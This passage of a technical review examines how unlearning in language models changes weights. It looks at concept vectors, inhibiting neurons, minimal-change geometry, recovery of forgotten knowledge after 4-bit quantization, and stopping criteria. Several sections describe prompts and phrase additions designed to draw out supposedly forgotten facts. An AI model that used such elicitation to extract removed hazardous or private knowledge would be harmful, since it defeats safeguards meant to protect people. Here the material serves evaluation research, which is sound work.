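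GPT-4 rated how clearly the vectors' top tokens expressed a concept, and the researchers reviewed the best candidates by hand. They then tested each candidate by adding random noise to it, and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed substantially while its answers about other concepts stayed similar. This left 105 concept vectors in Llama 2 and 180 in OLMo.

The table shows what unlearning did to these vectors in Llama 2. The first column of numbers compares the vector's 200 top tokens before and after unlearning, where 1 means the set is the same. The last two columns measure how closely the model's answers match those it gave before unlearning, where 1 again means no change.

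| Method | Overlap of top tokens | Distance moved | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.004 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.006 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| NPO with a retain term, value matrices only | 0.983 | 0.012 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| Direct damage to the concept vector | 0.022 | 6.429 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

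The likelihood-based methods changed the answers drastically but moved the concept vectors by only about 1% of their length or less. They also changed answers about other concepts nearly as much, so these runs were imprecise.

The concept vector was damaged directly by adding noise to it and then applying gradient ascent to it alone. Answers about the concept changed a great deal, whereas damaging a randomly chosen vector left them almost intact, so the concept vectors evidently matter. But other answers changed almost as much, so the table does not show that each vector matters only for its own concept. When the settings were varied on ten of the Llama concepts, the damage was more selective. Even prompts designed to get around unlearning then drew out almost nothing about the damaged concept (a score below 0.05), while answers about other concepts still scored 0.7 to 0.8.

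The run that trained only the value matrices complicates the third view. It changed the answers but hardly moved the concept vectors, so the effect must have come from other value vectors or from tiny changes to very many of them. A concept vector that hardly moves therefore does not show that unlearning worked through the coefficients.

Hong and colleagues also measured the coefficients of the ten Llama vectors. The average was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. Two prompts written to get around unlearning raised it to 3.07 and 3.14 after gradient difference, above the original model's 2.50. The same prompts also raised it in the original model, to 3.34 and 3.58. The rise after unlearning fits the idea that wording controls how strongly the model uses what it has stored, but the prompts don't specifically reverse unlearning. The fall from 2.50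 to 2.14 is only 14%, which seems too small to explain such a large change in the answers.

### What an unchanged vector proves

An unchanged value vector shows that those weights did not move, but not that they store the fact. A model that had never read about Stephen King would probably still have value vectors that favour "1947", because the year occurs in many other texts. The Harry Potter vector likewise favours a set of related words and does not by itself encode who Harry's best friends are.

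A fact about King also needs a key that responds to his name. Training could stop that key from responding without changing the value vector. The coefficient would then fall, and restoring it would bring back the year, but the weights would no longer connect King with 1947. Because the keys are also weights, this could count as erasure.

The model still gives the year when someone asks in another form, so some connection must have survived, as a defender of the third view could argue. But the evidence for that connection is the form dependence that the view was meant to explain, rather than the unchanged vector. The experiments on value vectors would support the view better if they included a model retrained without the fact. If that model's vectors favoured the same tokens, their survival after unlearning would be little evidence that the fact is still stored.

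### New inhibitors

Training can also leave both the value vector and its coefficient alone and add something that works against the answer. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this by measuring how much each neuron supports or inhibits an answer. By a neuron they mean a single number in the output of an attention or feed-forward component. Its influence on answer $y$ to question $x$ is

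$$A_i=h_i\times\frac{\partial p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is the neuron's activation, and the derivative is the change in the answer's probability per unit of activation. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.05 has an influence of 0.1 and supports the answer. With a derivative of −0.05 it would inhibit the answer equally strongly.

A neuron has one such value at every token of the prompt, so Yang and colleagues kept its highest and its lowest. They compared these before and after unlearning, averaged over the forget set:

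$$D_i^{+}=\text{mean}\big(\max A_i^{\text{before}}-\max A_i^{\text{after}}\big),\qquad D_i^{-}=\text{mean}\big(\min A_i^{\text{before}}-\min A_i^{\text{after}}\big)$$

$D^{+}$ is the loss of supporting influence, which the paper regards as real erasure. $D^{-}$ is the growth of inhibiting influence. The paper calls the neurons behind that growth spurious unlearning neurons, because they hide the fact without removing it.

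The main experiments used a Llama model with three billion weights and questions about celebrities. Most of the unlearning methods, including likelihood-based ones, increased inhibiting influence much more than they reduced supporting influence. Gradient difference reduced support only in the last layers. New inhibition appeared mainly in the parts of attention that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, so it may have cut the link between the celebrity's name and the answer.

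The measure can exaggerate inhibition. The derivative of a token's probability with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5. If unlearning lowers an answer's probability from 99% to 50%, the influence of every neuron, supporting or inhibiting, can grow about 25-fold while the balance between support and inhibition stays the same. Yang and colleagues set negative values of $D^{+}$ to zero, so they count the growth of inhibition but ignore the growth of support. They report separately that support also grew under gradient difference.

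Another of their tests avoids this problem. They multiplied the states of intermediate layers by the output matrix and checked whether the correct answer scored higher than a random wrong one. A model that had lost the facts should rank the correct answer higher about half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, the tested model did so only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. It must still have distinguished right answers from wrong ones to rank the right ones lower so consistently.

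To test whether the inhibitors matter, Yang and colleagues added a penalty on them to gradient difference and called the method SSIUU:

$$L_{\text{SSIUU}}=L_{\text{GD}}+\lambda\sum_{i\in I^{-}}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_F}\big(A_i^{(t-1)}-A_i^{(t)}\big)^2$$

$I^{-}$ is the set of neurons whose influence is negative at training step $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when an inhibitor's influence changes from one step to the next. Existing inhibitors, which the model may need for ordinary language, can stay as they are, but training has to lower the answer's probability mainly by weakening the neurons that support it. To save computation, the program calculates influence here for individual weights instead of activations.

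With the penalty, support fell in many layers and components, inhibition grew much less, and the intermediate layers ranked correct answers at chance level. The model also kept slightly more of its other knowledge about celebrities, with 84.7% accuracy compared with 81.0% for plain gradient difference. The forgetting also lasted better. When Yang and colleagues retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten questions, accuracy on the rest reached 15% with the penalty and 48% without it. However, NPO reached 18% without any such penalty, a difference of about one question in a forget set of only about 33.

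It is less clear how far these results bear on wording. Training used plain questions and answers but continued until accuracy on multiple-choice versions fell to chance, so the inhibitors also worked in a form that the training did not include. An inhibitor that responds to a celebrity's name could suppress a fact in every question that mentions the name. Forgetting would depend on form only if the inhibitor responded to the phrasing. One could test whether new inhibitors tie forgetting to the trained form by running gradient difference with and without the penalty and comparing the models on reworded questions.

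### Which words of the question still matter

If unlearning disrupts a route that starts from particular words, the model should rely less on those words afterwards. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested this with a method called UNPACT, which needs only the model's inputs and output probabilities. It removes one token $x_i$ from the prompt $x$ and records the change in the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, written LP:

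$$C(x_i,y)=\text{LP}(x,y)-\text{LP}(x\setminus\{x_i\},y)$$

The tokens with the largest positive values are the key tokens for that answer. One question is about the pay rise that nurses and other health workers in NHS Scotland accepted from April 2023. Before unlearning, the model's answer was 6.5% and depended on words such as "rise" and "Scotland". After unlearning, its answer was 7% and no longer depended on those words.

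Zhang and colleagues compared the key tokens before and after unlearning for three models and six methods. On news articles, after unlearning with NPO and an ordinary retain loss, the key tokens stayed similar in 81% of the questions that the model still answered correctly but in only 24% of those it now got wrong. For gradient ascent with the same retain loss, the figures were 56% and 32%. On WMDP's multiple-choice questions, the difference between the two groups was small, at 9 percentage points for NPO and 1 for gradient ascent.

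These differences do not show that losing focus on the key tokens caused the forgetting. UNPACT calculates the key tokens for whatever answer the model gives, so when the answer changes from 6.5% to 7%, the key tokens may well change too, whatever caused the new answer.

A second experiment comes closer to a causal test. Zhang and colleagues added a phrase such as "Your answer should focus on" to the end of the question, followed by some of the original model's key tokens and a question word such as "How", and tried different selections of these words. On the news articles, this recovered 73% of the forgotten answers after NPO with the ordinary retain loss, and 28% after gradient ascent. On the Harry Potter books, it recovered 27% and 43%.

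The donor objection is much weaker here. The original model helps choose the words, but the phrase only repeats what the question already contains and brings in no internal states. The result also concerns wording directly, since a small addition to the prompt was enough to bring back an answer.

But a model that gets several attempts at a question can guess several times. On four-option questions, four independent guesses would include the right letter 68% of the time, so the recovery rates of 49% for NPO and 60% for gradient ascent on WMDP prove little. Answers to the news questions are harder to guess, though even the retrained model in MUSE scored 33 out of 100 on them. As a comparison for their prompts, Zhang and colleagues sampled repeatedly from the same unlearned model, and this recovered 54% of the news answers after NPO. Giving the same prompts to a retrained model would show how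 many answers extra attempts can produce when the fact isn't stored.

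## Fourth view: training settles for the cheapest change

According to the third view, training changes how a model retrieves a fact and leaves the fact in the weights. That leaves open why training would take this course. The fourth view gives a reason, in four premises:

1. Many different weight changes would make the forget texts unlikely.
2. Training starts from the original weights and takes small steps, so it tends to end at a small change.
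3. Blocking the trained wording takes a smaller change than removing the fact.
4. A retain term widens the difference, because the weights that hold the fact also serve texts the model should keep.

"Cheap" here refers to the total size of the weight change, not to computing time. If all four premises hold, training should block the trained wording and leave other wordings working. (The new inhibiting neurons described under the third view would be one cheap way of doing so.)

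### The smallest change in a linear model

The argument becomes precise if log-probabilities respond linearly to small weight changes. Let $g$ be the gradient of the forget text's log-probability at the original weights, and let $r_1, r_2, \dots$ be the same gradients for the retain texts. The cheapest weight change $\delta$ that lowers the forget text's log-probability by $d$ and leaves the retain texts alone solves

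$$\min_\delta\ \tfrac12\|\delta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g\cdot\delta=-d\quad\text{and}\quad r_j\cdot\delta=0\ \text{ for every } j$$

Let $P$ be the projection that removes from a vector every part lying along the retain gradients. The solution is

$$\delta^*=-d\,\frac{Pg}{\|Pg\|^2}$$

Any movement along a retain gradient would break the second condition, and any movement at right angles to $Pg$ would add length without lowering the forget text's probability. The change therefore follows what is left of the forget gradient. If another wording of the fact has the gradient $g'$, its log-probability changes by

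$$g'\cdot\delta^*=-d\,\frac{\|Pg'\|}{\|Pg\|}\cos(Pg',Pg)$$

The cosine measures how closely the projected gradients for the two wordings align. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.2 and the projected gradients have equal length. Lowering the answer's natural log-probability by 10 in the trained wording then lowers it by 2 in the paraphrase. If the answer's probability was 0.9 in both wordings, it falls to about 0.00004 in the trained wording and 0.12 in the paraphrase, where it may still be the model's most likely answer.

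These figures may even exaggerate the loss on the paraphrase. The push on a token grows as the token becomes less likely, so the response is far from linear over this range. The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, respond more evenly. If the paraphrase loses a fifth as much in log-odds as the trained wording, the probability of its answer falls to about 0.43.

The model also gives the size of the change needed to remove the fact altogether. If the projected gradients have length 1 and every pair of wordings has an alignment of 0.2, lowering one wording by 10 nats takes a change of length 10, and lowering two by 10 nats each takes a change of length 12.9. However many wordings there are, the length never exceeds 22.4, because training can move the weights along the part that all the gradients share. Removing the fact from every wording therefore takes a change at most about 2.2 times as long as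 blocking one wording, or 1.4 times as long if the alignment is 0.5.

### What the retain set adds to the price

A retain set can raise or lower the alignment. Suppose that half of each gradient's squared length belongs to a part shared by all wordings and half to the particular wording, which makes the alignment 0.5. The shared part might involve the attention heads that extract King's birth year, which the model also uses for other people's biographies. If the retain texts rule out half the length of the shared part and nothing else, the alignment falls to 0.2. Blocking the trained wording then takes a change 26% longer than before, while a change along the shared part must be twice as long as before, which illustrates the fourth premise.

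The retain texts may instead share the forget text's phrasing, as TOFU's do. If they halve the length of the wording-specific part, the paraphrase loses 8 nats for every 10 that the trained wording loses, up from 5. The fourth premise therefore holds only for retain sets that overlap more with the fact's machinery than with its phrasing.

Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, work out a closely related model for linear regression. In their formulas, training on a forget input $x_f$ affects any other input $x_a$ through

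$$k(x_a,x_f)=x_a^\top H_r^{-1}x_f$$

$H_r$ is the curvature of the retain loss, which is high in directions that matter a lot for the retain data. Its inverse shrinks components along those directions without eliminating them, much as a real retain term would. When $x_a$ is a paraphrase, the expression corresponds to the alignment above, although Zhao and colleagues do not test paraphrases.

They tested a version for nonlinear networks on small image classifiers, using training endpoints very close to a retrained model. Predicted and actual output differences correlated at 0.89 to 0.98 on the forget set and 0.72 to 0.97 on the retain set. For a one-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU, they could only rank examples. The rank correlation was 0.26 to 0.49 for how much unlearning disturbed each retain example and 0.14 to 0.29 for how far each forget example ended from the retrained model, no better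 than rankings by simple measures such as each example's loss. So the geometry has some predictive value in a language model, but not enough to estimate how much of a fact survives in a given wording.

### Does training end at a small change?

The first premise is the safest. The imaginary filter of the first view shows that very different models can satisfy the same loss, and Zhao and colleagues found this in practice. They used four methods to train small networks to forget one class of handwritten digit. With all four, the networks reached nearly the same loss on the forgotten digits and classified none of them correctly. But the typical distance between their raw outputs and those of a retrained model varied by a factor of 58 across the methods.

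The second premise has been proved for simpler problems. *Direction Matters* (2020) gives the standard reasoning for linear regression with more weights than data. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that combine those inputs. It ends at the weight setting closest to the start, out of all those that fit the data perfectly. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) extends this to wide networks that behave almost linearly. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that one kind of nonlinear model also ends near the smallest solution, given high-dimensional data and a suitable starting point.

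Fine-tuning is a good case for applying these results because it only slightly changes a model that already works. *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity* (2023) treats fine-tuned deep networks as nearly linear and finds experimentally that its predictions hold for them. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports earlier work by Ren and Sutherland in which the relative influence of one training example on others stayed roughly stable during language model fine-tuning.

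Unlearning differs from the setting of the proofs in two ways, the first of which is the optimizer. Most researchers use AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight that hardly affects the forget text can move about as far as one that affects it strongly. *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity* explains that the quantity training keeps small depends on the update rule. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, adds that it also depends on the architecture and the scale of the starting weights. Training with AdamW may still favour a small change, but under a different measure of size, so different changes may count as small.

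The proofs also assume that the loss has a finite target, where training can stop. Gradient ascent has no such target, and NPO only approaches its lowest value as the probability approaches zero. In the linear model, plain gradient ascent on one text always makes the smallest change that produces the drop reached so far, but it keeps going. The final size of the change then depends mostly on when the researcher stops training or, for NPO, on how quickly the gradient shrinks.

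Continued ascent also leaves the region where the linear model applies. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect": when training pushes down an output that is already unlikely, nearly all the alternatives lose probability and the most likely one gains it. The effect is stronger when the output is less likely to begin with. Zhao and colleagues found that, for gradient ascent without a retain term, the linear predictions were uninformative and the outputs had moved far from the retrained model's. Such runs often end in collapse, which is a much larger change than forgetting a birth year requires.

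Even with a retain term, training may have no stable endpoint. In Zhao and colleagues' linear regression, the gradient difference loss has a minimum only if the weight on the forget loss is small enough relative to the curvature of the retain loss. If the weight is larger, the combined loss keeps falling indefinitely. The fourth view therefore fits NPO with a retain term best and plain gradient ascent worst.

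### What rounding the weights brings back

The main evidence that unlearning makes only small changes comes from quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding the weights to 4 bits undoes much of the unlearning. Averaged over methods with a retain term, their models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and rounding raised this to 83%.

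The table gives their scores for MUSE's news articles before and after rounding to 4 bits.

| Model | Wording | Questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| NPO | 0 → 16.2 | 0 → 25.4 | 0 → 27.9 |
| Gradient difference | 0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 |
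| NPO with a retain term | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 |

In the retrained model, which serves as an important control, rounding hardly changed the scores on the forgotten articles, so rounding does not create knowledge that a model lacks. After rounding, the models trained with a retain term scored close to the rounded original on nearly every measure and no longer showed damage on the retain questions. Plain gradient ascent stayed at zero because its change was large enough to survive rounding, and NPO without a retain term fell in between.

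Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, summarize the news-article results differently, reporting that the unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge before rounding and 54% after. These percentages match the scores for word-for-word recall, averaged over the four methods with a retain term. On questions about the articles, the same models kept 54% before rounding and 81% after. The original model keeps only 59% of its recall and 85% of its question score when rounded, so the unlearned models recovered almost everything that any 4-bit version could have. The underlying scores are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so the summary is not an independent replication.

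In other runs on the same benchmark, the forgotten text did not return after rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient difference reduced word-for-word recall of the Harry Potter books from 99.7 to 0, and that recall stayed at 0 after rounding to 4 bits. On the news articles, recall under NPO with a retain term was 26.9 before rounding and 23.9 after. Whether forgotten text returns evidently depends on details of the training.

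### Why a small change can disappear

Zhang and colleagues explain the return by the width of the rounding intervals. Simple quantization to $N$ bits replaces a weight $w$ with

$$Q(w)=q\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{q}\right),\qquad q=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where the maximum is over a block of weights. In their example the largest weight is 200. The step $q$ is then 25 at 4 bits, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. At 8 bits the step is about 1.6. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5, the 4-bit version is zero both times, while the 8-bit version changes. A small learning rate and a retain term keep the weights close to their original values, so the rounded unlearned model is nearly the same as the rounded original. This would also explain why rounding to 8 bits left the unlearning intact.

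*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured the changes that gradient difference made to a Llama 2 model trained on the news articles. The weights moved by 0.00003 on average, and 83% did not move at all. Over 99.9% stayed in the same 4-bit interval. The paper set these intervals over a whole layer's matrix or the whole model, but practical quantizers use narrower ones.

A high overlap does not by itself erase a change. At 8 bits, 99% of the weights in Mishra and Mehreen's comparison also stayed in the same interval, yet 8-bit rounding preserved the forgetting in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. The change can survive because the few weights that cross a boundary move by a full step. If training raises a million weights by a hundredth of a step each, and their starting positions within the intervals are random, about 10,000 of them cross a boundary, so the total movement is about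 the same as before rounding. Rounding adds noise, but it largely averages out over so many weights.

In *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) start from this observation and trace the return of forgotten text to a different kind of rounding, during training. Five of the seven public unlearning programs they audited, including the one Zhang and colleagues used, by default keep the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, when training on a single processor. Near 0.02, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.00012 apart. A training step of 0.00001 is too small to reach the next number, so the program rounds the weight back to its old value, and the same happens at the next step. Near 0.001, the gaps are 16 times narrower, so a step of that size does change the weight.

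As a result, only weights near zero can move. When Yuan and Yuan ran NPO with a retain term on the news articles, 83% of the weights did not change, the same share Mishra and Mehreen report. Of those that did, 99% had started within 0.004 of zero. A coarse 4-bit format maps most weights in that range to zero or close to it, which erases their changes, and almost no weights outside it changed.

They then changed only how the program rounds after each step. Under stochastic rounding, a step that covers a tenth of the gap to the next number moves the weight there one time in ten, so small steps add up correctly on average. With this change, 92% of the weights moved. After ten passes through the data, both versions had a recall score of zero, but then rounding the weights to 4 bits raised it to 30.2 with the standard method and to only 0.09 with stochastic rounding. In runs stopped earlier, where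 neither version had over-forgotten, rounding to 4 bits raised recall from 9.1 to 34.0 with the standard method and from 10.8 to 12.8 with stochastic rounding.

Yuan and Yuan also tested a one-billion-parameter model on TOFU, using full 32-bit precision so that no weights froze by accident. They let the same number of weights change in each run but varied which ones. When only the weights nearest zero could change, the average probability of the forgotten answers rose by 26 percentage points after 4-bit rounding. It did not rise when the weights were chosen at random or were the largest ones. The size of the changes also matters, because a 40% higher learning rate reduced the rise from 26 points to 7 even though nearly all the changed weights were still close to zero.

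These results make quantization a less reliable measure of how little unlearning changes a model. In the early-stopped runs, the typical change to a weight was only 25% larger with 32-bit storage than with the standard format, yet the forgetting mostly survived rounding. The large share of unmoved weights seems to come mainly from the storage format, rather than from a tendency of training to change as little as possible. Unlearning does make small changes by any ordinary standard, but how much forgotten text returns after rounding depends heavily on where those changes fall, and a different storage format can nearly eliminate the return.

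### Sharp minima

Wang and colleagues propose another account of the same failure. They argue that unlearning ends in a sharp minimum, a narrow region of weight settings outside which forgetting quickly breaks down. If rounding shifts the weights $W$ by $\epsilon$, the loss becomes approximately

$$L(W+\epsilon)\approx L(W)+\nabla L(W)\cdot\epsilon+\tfrac12\,\epsilon^\top H\epsilon$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. When curvature is high, even a small $\epsilon$ can raise the loss a lot. Wang and colleagues plotted the forget and retain losses around an unlearned model along two random directions in weight space, and the forget loss rose much more steeply than the retain loss.

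They also tried to make the forgetting less fragile by updating only selected layers and simulating rounding during training for the weights that matter most to the forget loss and least to the retain loss. With NPO and a retain term, this lowered the 4-bit model's score on questions about the forgotten articles from 51.4 to 34.3, but its score on the retain questions also fell, from 48.2 to 37.2. The gain does not establish that sharpness was the cause, since training with simulated rounding should help the forgetting survive rounding whatever the shape of the loss.

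A sharp minimum does not explain the table above well. A random push out of a narrow region would spoil the forgetting, but it would not repair the unrelated damage from unlearning. Rounding raised gradient difference's score on the retain questions from 34.2 to 47.7, almost exactly the original model's score after rounding. That looks more like a return to the original weights than a move in a random direction. The results with stochastic rounding are also evidence against a sharp minimum, because the same 4-bit format shifts those models' weights by far more than unlearning did but leaves most of the forgetting intact.

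Sharpness would matter for form dependence if forgetting that is fragile to changes in the weights were also fragile to changes in the prompt. There is a formal link. For a single matrix $W$, replacing the input $x$ with $x'$ has the same effect as keeping $x$ and changing the matrix:

$$Wx'=(W+E)\,x,\qquad E=\frac{W(x'-x)\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

Rewording a question thus resembles a particular shift of the weights, and a model with a broad region of low forget loss might tolerate more rewordings. But $E$ is a very unusual direction, so flatness along random directions is weak evidence of flatness along $E$. *SAUL* (2026), which applies sharpness-aware training to unlearning, describes a suitable test set. It contains one paraphrase of each TOFU question, which has the same answer but a different sentence structure, and shares no more than three consecutive words with the original. The paraphrases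 are not used in training.

### Small changes are not always narrow

Even if unlearning settles for the smallest change, that change need not affect only the trained wording. In the linear model, the size of the change is $d/\|Pg\|$, which does not depend on the paraphrase. How much the paraphrase's likelihood falls depends on the alignment, and if the two wordings share most of their gradient, the smallest change lowers the likelihood of both. Rounding to 4 bits can erase a small change that removes the fact from every wording as easily as one that blocks a single sentence.

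Rounding experiments also mostly measure the return of the trained wording. In Yuan and Yuan's ten-pass runs, with weights stored at standard precision, NPO reduced recall of the articles to zero, but the question score was still 49.4. Rounding to 4 bits brought the recall back and left the question score at 48.4. The unlearning was already fully dependent on form before rounding, since the model had never lost the answers.

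The best support for the third premise comes from experiments that insert facts. In the fine-tuning runs of Meng and colleagues, a tight limit on the weight change cut success on paraphrases by nearly half but barely reduced it on the trained sentences, so in those runs the smaller change was clearly more tied to wording. But their edit of the lookup, also confined to a single layer, carried over to nearly all paraphrases, so a change can be limited to a small part of the network and still be general. There may be a general change close to the original weights that ordinary training does not find.

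In a rough comparison of Yuan and Yuan's early-stopped unlearning runs, the models had fairly similar recall scores, from 9 to 13, but differed in how well they answered questions about the same articles.

| How the weights were stored | Typical change per weight | Wording | Questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bfloat16 | 0.000087 | 9.1 | 41.4 | 39.5 |
| 32-bit | 0.000110 | 12.7 | 26.7 | 35.4 |
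| Bfloat16 with stochastic rounding | 0.000156 | 10.8 | 36.4 | 36.0 |

The model whose weights changed least kept the most knowledge when tested with questions, as the fourth view predicts. But the model whose weights changed most did not forget the most. The 32-bit model's weights changed less than those of the model with stochastic rounding, yet it forgot more of the content and scored almost the same on the retain questions. The comparison covers only three runs of each kind on one dataset, and the models trained for different lengths of time, so it only suggests that the size of the change matters and doesn't settle how the models rank. It also suggests that some of the form dependence in published results comes from weights that the training program could not change.

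How a change is distributed across the weights can matter as well as its total size. Plain gradient steps spread the change over every weight that affects the forget text, which keeps the total small and the change to each weight tiny. In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) train only the layers where the forget gradient is large relative to the retain gradient. They report that these concentrated updates leave less of the forgotten text after rounding than updates to the whole model. In the linear model, restricting the change to a few layers can only make it larger, so this method departs from the smallest solution. Whether this helps with other wordings depends on whether they share those layers.

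That overlap may depend on how the model first learned the fact. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) compares models that learned each fact from one description with models that learned it from several paraphrases. Across four combinations of dataset and model, unlearning was consistently more effective after training on paraphrases, and it preserved unrelated content better. The comparison did not measure gradients, but learning from several descriptions plausibly leads a model to rely on weights shared across them, which would raise the alignment between wordings. The smallest change that satisfies the loss would then also affect other wordings, so unlearning with the same loss and the same small steps could reach more wordings of a fact if the model had learned it from fifty sentences instead of one.

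## Fifth view: the unlearning was not pushed far enough

How much unlearning changes the weights depends largely on when the researcher stops training. According to the fifth view, unlearning stays tied to the trained wording mainly because training stops too early. The model loses the trained wording first because the loss acts on it directly. Other wordings of the same content rely on only some of the same weights, so they fade more slowly, but they would follow if the same loss had more steps, a higher learning rate or better settings.

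Extending the example from the fourth view shows how this could work. The answer again starts at probability 0.9 in every wording, and a paraphrase loses a fifth as much in log-odds as the trained wording. Suppose also that an unrelated fact from the retain set loses a twentieth as much as the trained wording.

| Fall in log-odds, trained wording | Trained wording | Paraphrase | Unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
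| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 20 | below 0.0001 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 40 | below 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.55 |

A researcher who stops at 10 finds that the model has lost the sentence but kept the fact. At 40 it has lost the paraphrase too, although the overlap between the two wordings has not changed. NPO would be slow to reach 40, because its weight $W$ would have fallen to about 0.05 by then (with $\beta$ at 0.1 and only the answer token changing). The last column shows the side effects of going further, which a retain term would have to reduce.

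### What counts as far enough

Unlearning could count as complete when the forget loss reaches a chosen level, when the model no longer gives the fact in wordings it was not trained on, or when its outputs match those of a retrained model. A low forget loss does not guarantee the other two. In the table, the trained wording already looks forgotten at 10, and Zhao and colleagues found that methods with nearly equal forget loss could produce models that differed widely from a retrained one.

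Many studies do not train towards any of these goals. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) note in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* that existing methods generally run for a fixed training budget, and researchers then choose among the saved models. The range of settings tried can be narrow. For real-world facts, *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) tunes its baselines over three or five passes through the data and learning rates from 0.000002 to 0.00001. On MUSE, it uses a single learning rate for ten passes.

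Di Gennaro and colleagues propose a rule for stopping during training. Their method, MASC, compares each token of a forget text with the model's most likely alternatives and stops once few enough tokens still dominate. If at most a share $\alpha$ of an answer's $T$ tokens have a probability above $\rho$, then

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\le\rho^{\lceil(1-\alpha)T\rceil}$$

For a 30-token answer with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the probability of generating the whole answer is below one in 100 million. But three tokens are exempt, and they could be the author's name. The bound covers only exact reproduction, so a model can satisfy it and still retain the fact.

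Some studies use stricter standards. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) tunes each method so that its runs range from barely changing the model to reaching a target level of forgetting. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* scores the whole trade-off curve instead of one stopping point. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) compares answers to rephrased questions with those of a model that never learned the forget set. On questions about Harry Potter, the probabilities differed by up to 43%.

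### The order in which wording and content fade

The most direct evidence that form dependence is an early stage comes from Cheng and Amiri. They took the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ and tested models at evenly spaced points on the straight line between them:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_u$$

The models behaved much like the original for a good part of the way, and strong forgetting set in only near certain points. On MUSE, word-for-word recall fell before the score on questions about the content did. Cheng and Amiri call this pattern "suppress first, unlearn later".

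Training did not follow the straight line, so the models on it may not resemble any actual stage of training. The order could also have a simpler cause, because reciting a passage takes many more correct predictions in a row than giving a short answer. If the probability of every token fell from 0.99 to 0.95, the chance of reciting 50 tokens exactly would drop from 61% to 8%, but the chance of producing a four-token answer would drop only from 96% to 81%. MUSE gives partial credit for overlapping words, which reduces this effect, but recitation could still fade first when training weakens everything equally.

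The order also does not show that the content is eventually removed. The line ends at the finished model, and on MUSE's news articles, NPO with a retain term often left most of the answers intact at that point.

Cheng and Amiri also interpolated between unlearned models and retrained ones. For most methods, though not NPO, the forgetting scores did not change smoothly between the two, which they interpret as a sign that unlearning and retraining work by different mechanisms. For those methods, there is less reason to expect more of the same training to lead to the retrained model.

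### Higher learning rates and longer training

Better tuning can make forgetting deeper. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* introduces the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which is 0 if a fact is intact inside the model and 1 if it is erased to the level of a retrained model. On TOFU, the best NPO setting by the usual criteria had a learning rate of 0.00002 and a UDS of 0.619. When UDS was added to the selection criteria, the best learning rate was 0.00005 and UDS rose by 0.199, past the 0.77 threshold that best separates models that learned the forget set from models that never did. The criteria also include general usefulness, so a collapsed model could not have been selected.

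AltPO, which also trains on plausible alternative answers, gained little. The same change in criteria doubled its number of passes but added only 0.016 to a score of 0.816. The test used a one-billion-parameter model. Because UDS uses internal states from the original questions, the test shows that NPO had been undertrained by this measure, but it does not show that the better setting removed the facts when the questions are worded differently.

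Poor settings can also make a whole method look incapable of forgetting. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares RMU with KL minimization, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the outputs on the retain set, in a model that handles images and text. At a learning rate of 0.00001, KL minimization seemed to have no effect and RMU did clearly better. At 0.00005, KL minimization did far better than RMU. Yuan and Yuan also found that common training programs can round small steps away, in which case taking more steps at a low rate is no substitute for raising the rate.

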